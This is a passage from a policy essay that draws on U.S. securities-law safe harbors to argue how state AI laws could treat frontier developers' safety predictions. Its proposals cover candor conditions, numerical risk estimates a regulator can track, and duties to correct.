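Companies made a similar argument to Congress. One speaker quoted in the Congressional Record (1995) cited a study in which more than two-thirds of venture capital firms were reluctant to discuss their performance publicly because of the threat of lawsuits. But these firms had an interest in weaker liability. A 1997 SEC report, described in FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, found that companies hadn't used the new safe harbor to publish more or better forecasts. The report covered only about the first year under the law, and some companies may have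 been waiting to see how courts would interpret it. Still, the finding suggests that generous protection doesn't by itself make companies more open.

AI developers also face a smaller threat than those companies did. Private securities suits cost companies and their insurers $1.4 billion in settlements in 1994, according to the U.S. Senate. Under the state AI laws, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a misleading statement, and California caps them at $1 million per violation.

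The Supreme Court gave two replies to Omnicare's version of the argument. Companies have strong commercial reasons to promote their products, and a company worried about an opinion can explain its basis or admit that it is tentative. The justices thought it would be "all to the good" if the threat of liability discouraged misleading opinions. Both replies apply fairly well to reassuring claims about AI, but they don't help much with alarming ones, because a developer has little to gain commercially from telling the public that its model might be dangerous.

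Mandatory reporting limits how much a large developer can withhold. If it stops saying "we believe the model is safe," readers will still get the required summaries of its risk assessments, which are more useful. But the summaries can be short, and researchers don't have to give candid interviews. The three laws don't require smaller frontier developers to publish risk assessments, although these developers also have less to fear because they face no penalty for a misleading statement.

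The "reasonable" requirement therefore seems likely to discourage some voluntary discussion. A legislature could limit this effect by applying the requirement only to official reports and company-approved statements, and by protecting employees' sincere personal opinions, even badly argued ones. Employees shouldn't need documented evidence to guess on a podcast how likely a disaster is.

### What should a developer do to earn protection?

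A candor condition could protect a failed prediction if the developer believed it, told the regulator the main evidence for and against it, explained how uncertain it was, and corrected it when the facts changed. A prediction that didn't meet these requirements wouldn't automatically be a violation, but the developer would have to prove that it was reasonable.

For the cyberattack claim, the developer might write: "The model failed all 30 two-hour attacks and succeeded in one of five twenty-hour attacks. We put the chance of a major unsupervised attack within a year at 1% to 4%." The regulator could see the basis for this estimate, even if it disagreed. If some details would help attackers, the developer could disclose those details only to the regulator.

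Numerical predictions would also let the regulator check a developer's record over time. If a developer gives each of 20 models a 5% chance of escape, and the risks are independent, the chance that five or more escape is about one in 400. Five escapes would therefore be good evidence that the developer's estimates are too optimistic, though a single escape would prove very little. In 1975 the SEC proposed a similar check that would have made companies print their old forecasts next to the actual results, but it withdrew the proposal the next year after opposition. For AI, the comparison would have to use fairly common events, such as contained escapes or failed filters, because the regulator can't wait for enough catastrophes to calculate an average. Some developers will have no good basis for a percentage, and they should be able to say so rather than invent one.

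Correction matters more for a safety claim than for a sales forecast, because a sales forecast goes out of date when the next results arrive, while a system card can stay online as long as people use the model. Another of the SEC's abandoned proposals would have required a company to report when it had reason to believe that a public forecast no longer had a reasonable basis. An AI regulator could require developers to do the same within a few days. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its protection from that date, but it wouldn't become liable for having made an honest prediction.

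The three-year exclusion for companies with a record of fraud is also worth copying, because a regulator has less reason to assume good faith from a developer that has recently deceived it. The exclusion for initial public offerings is not worth copying, because its closest equivalent would remove protection from predictions in an application for approval of a new model, when the regulator most needs the developer's honest guess about what could go wrong.
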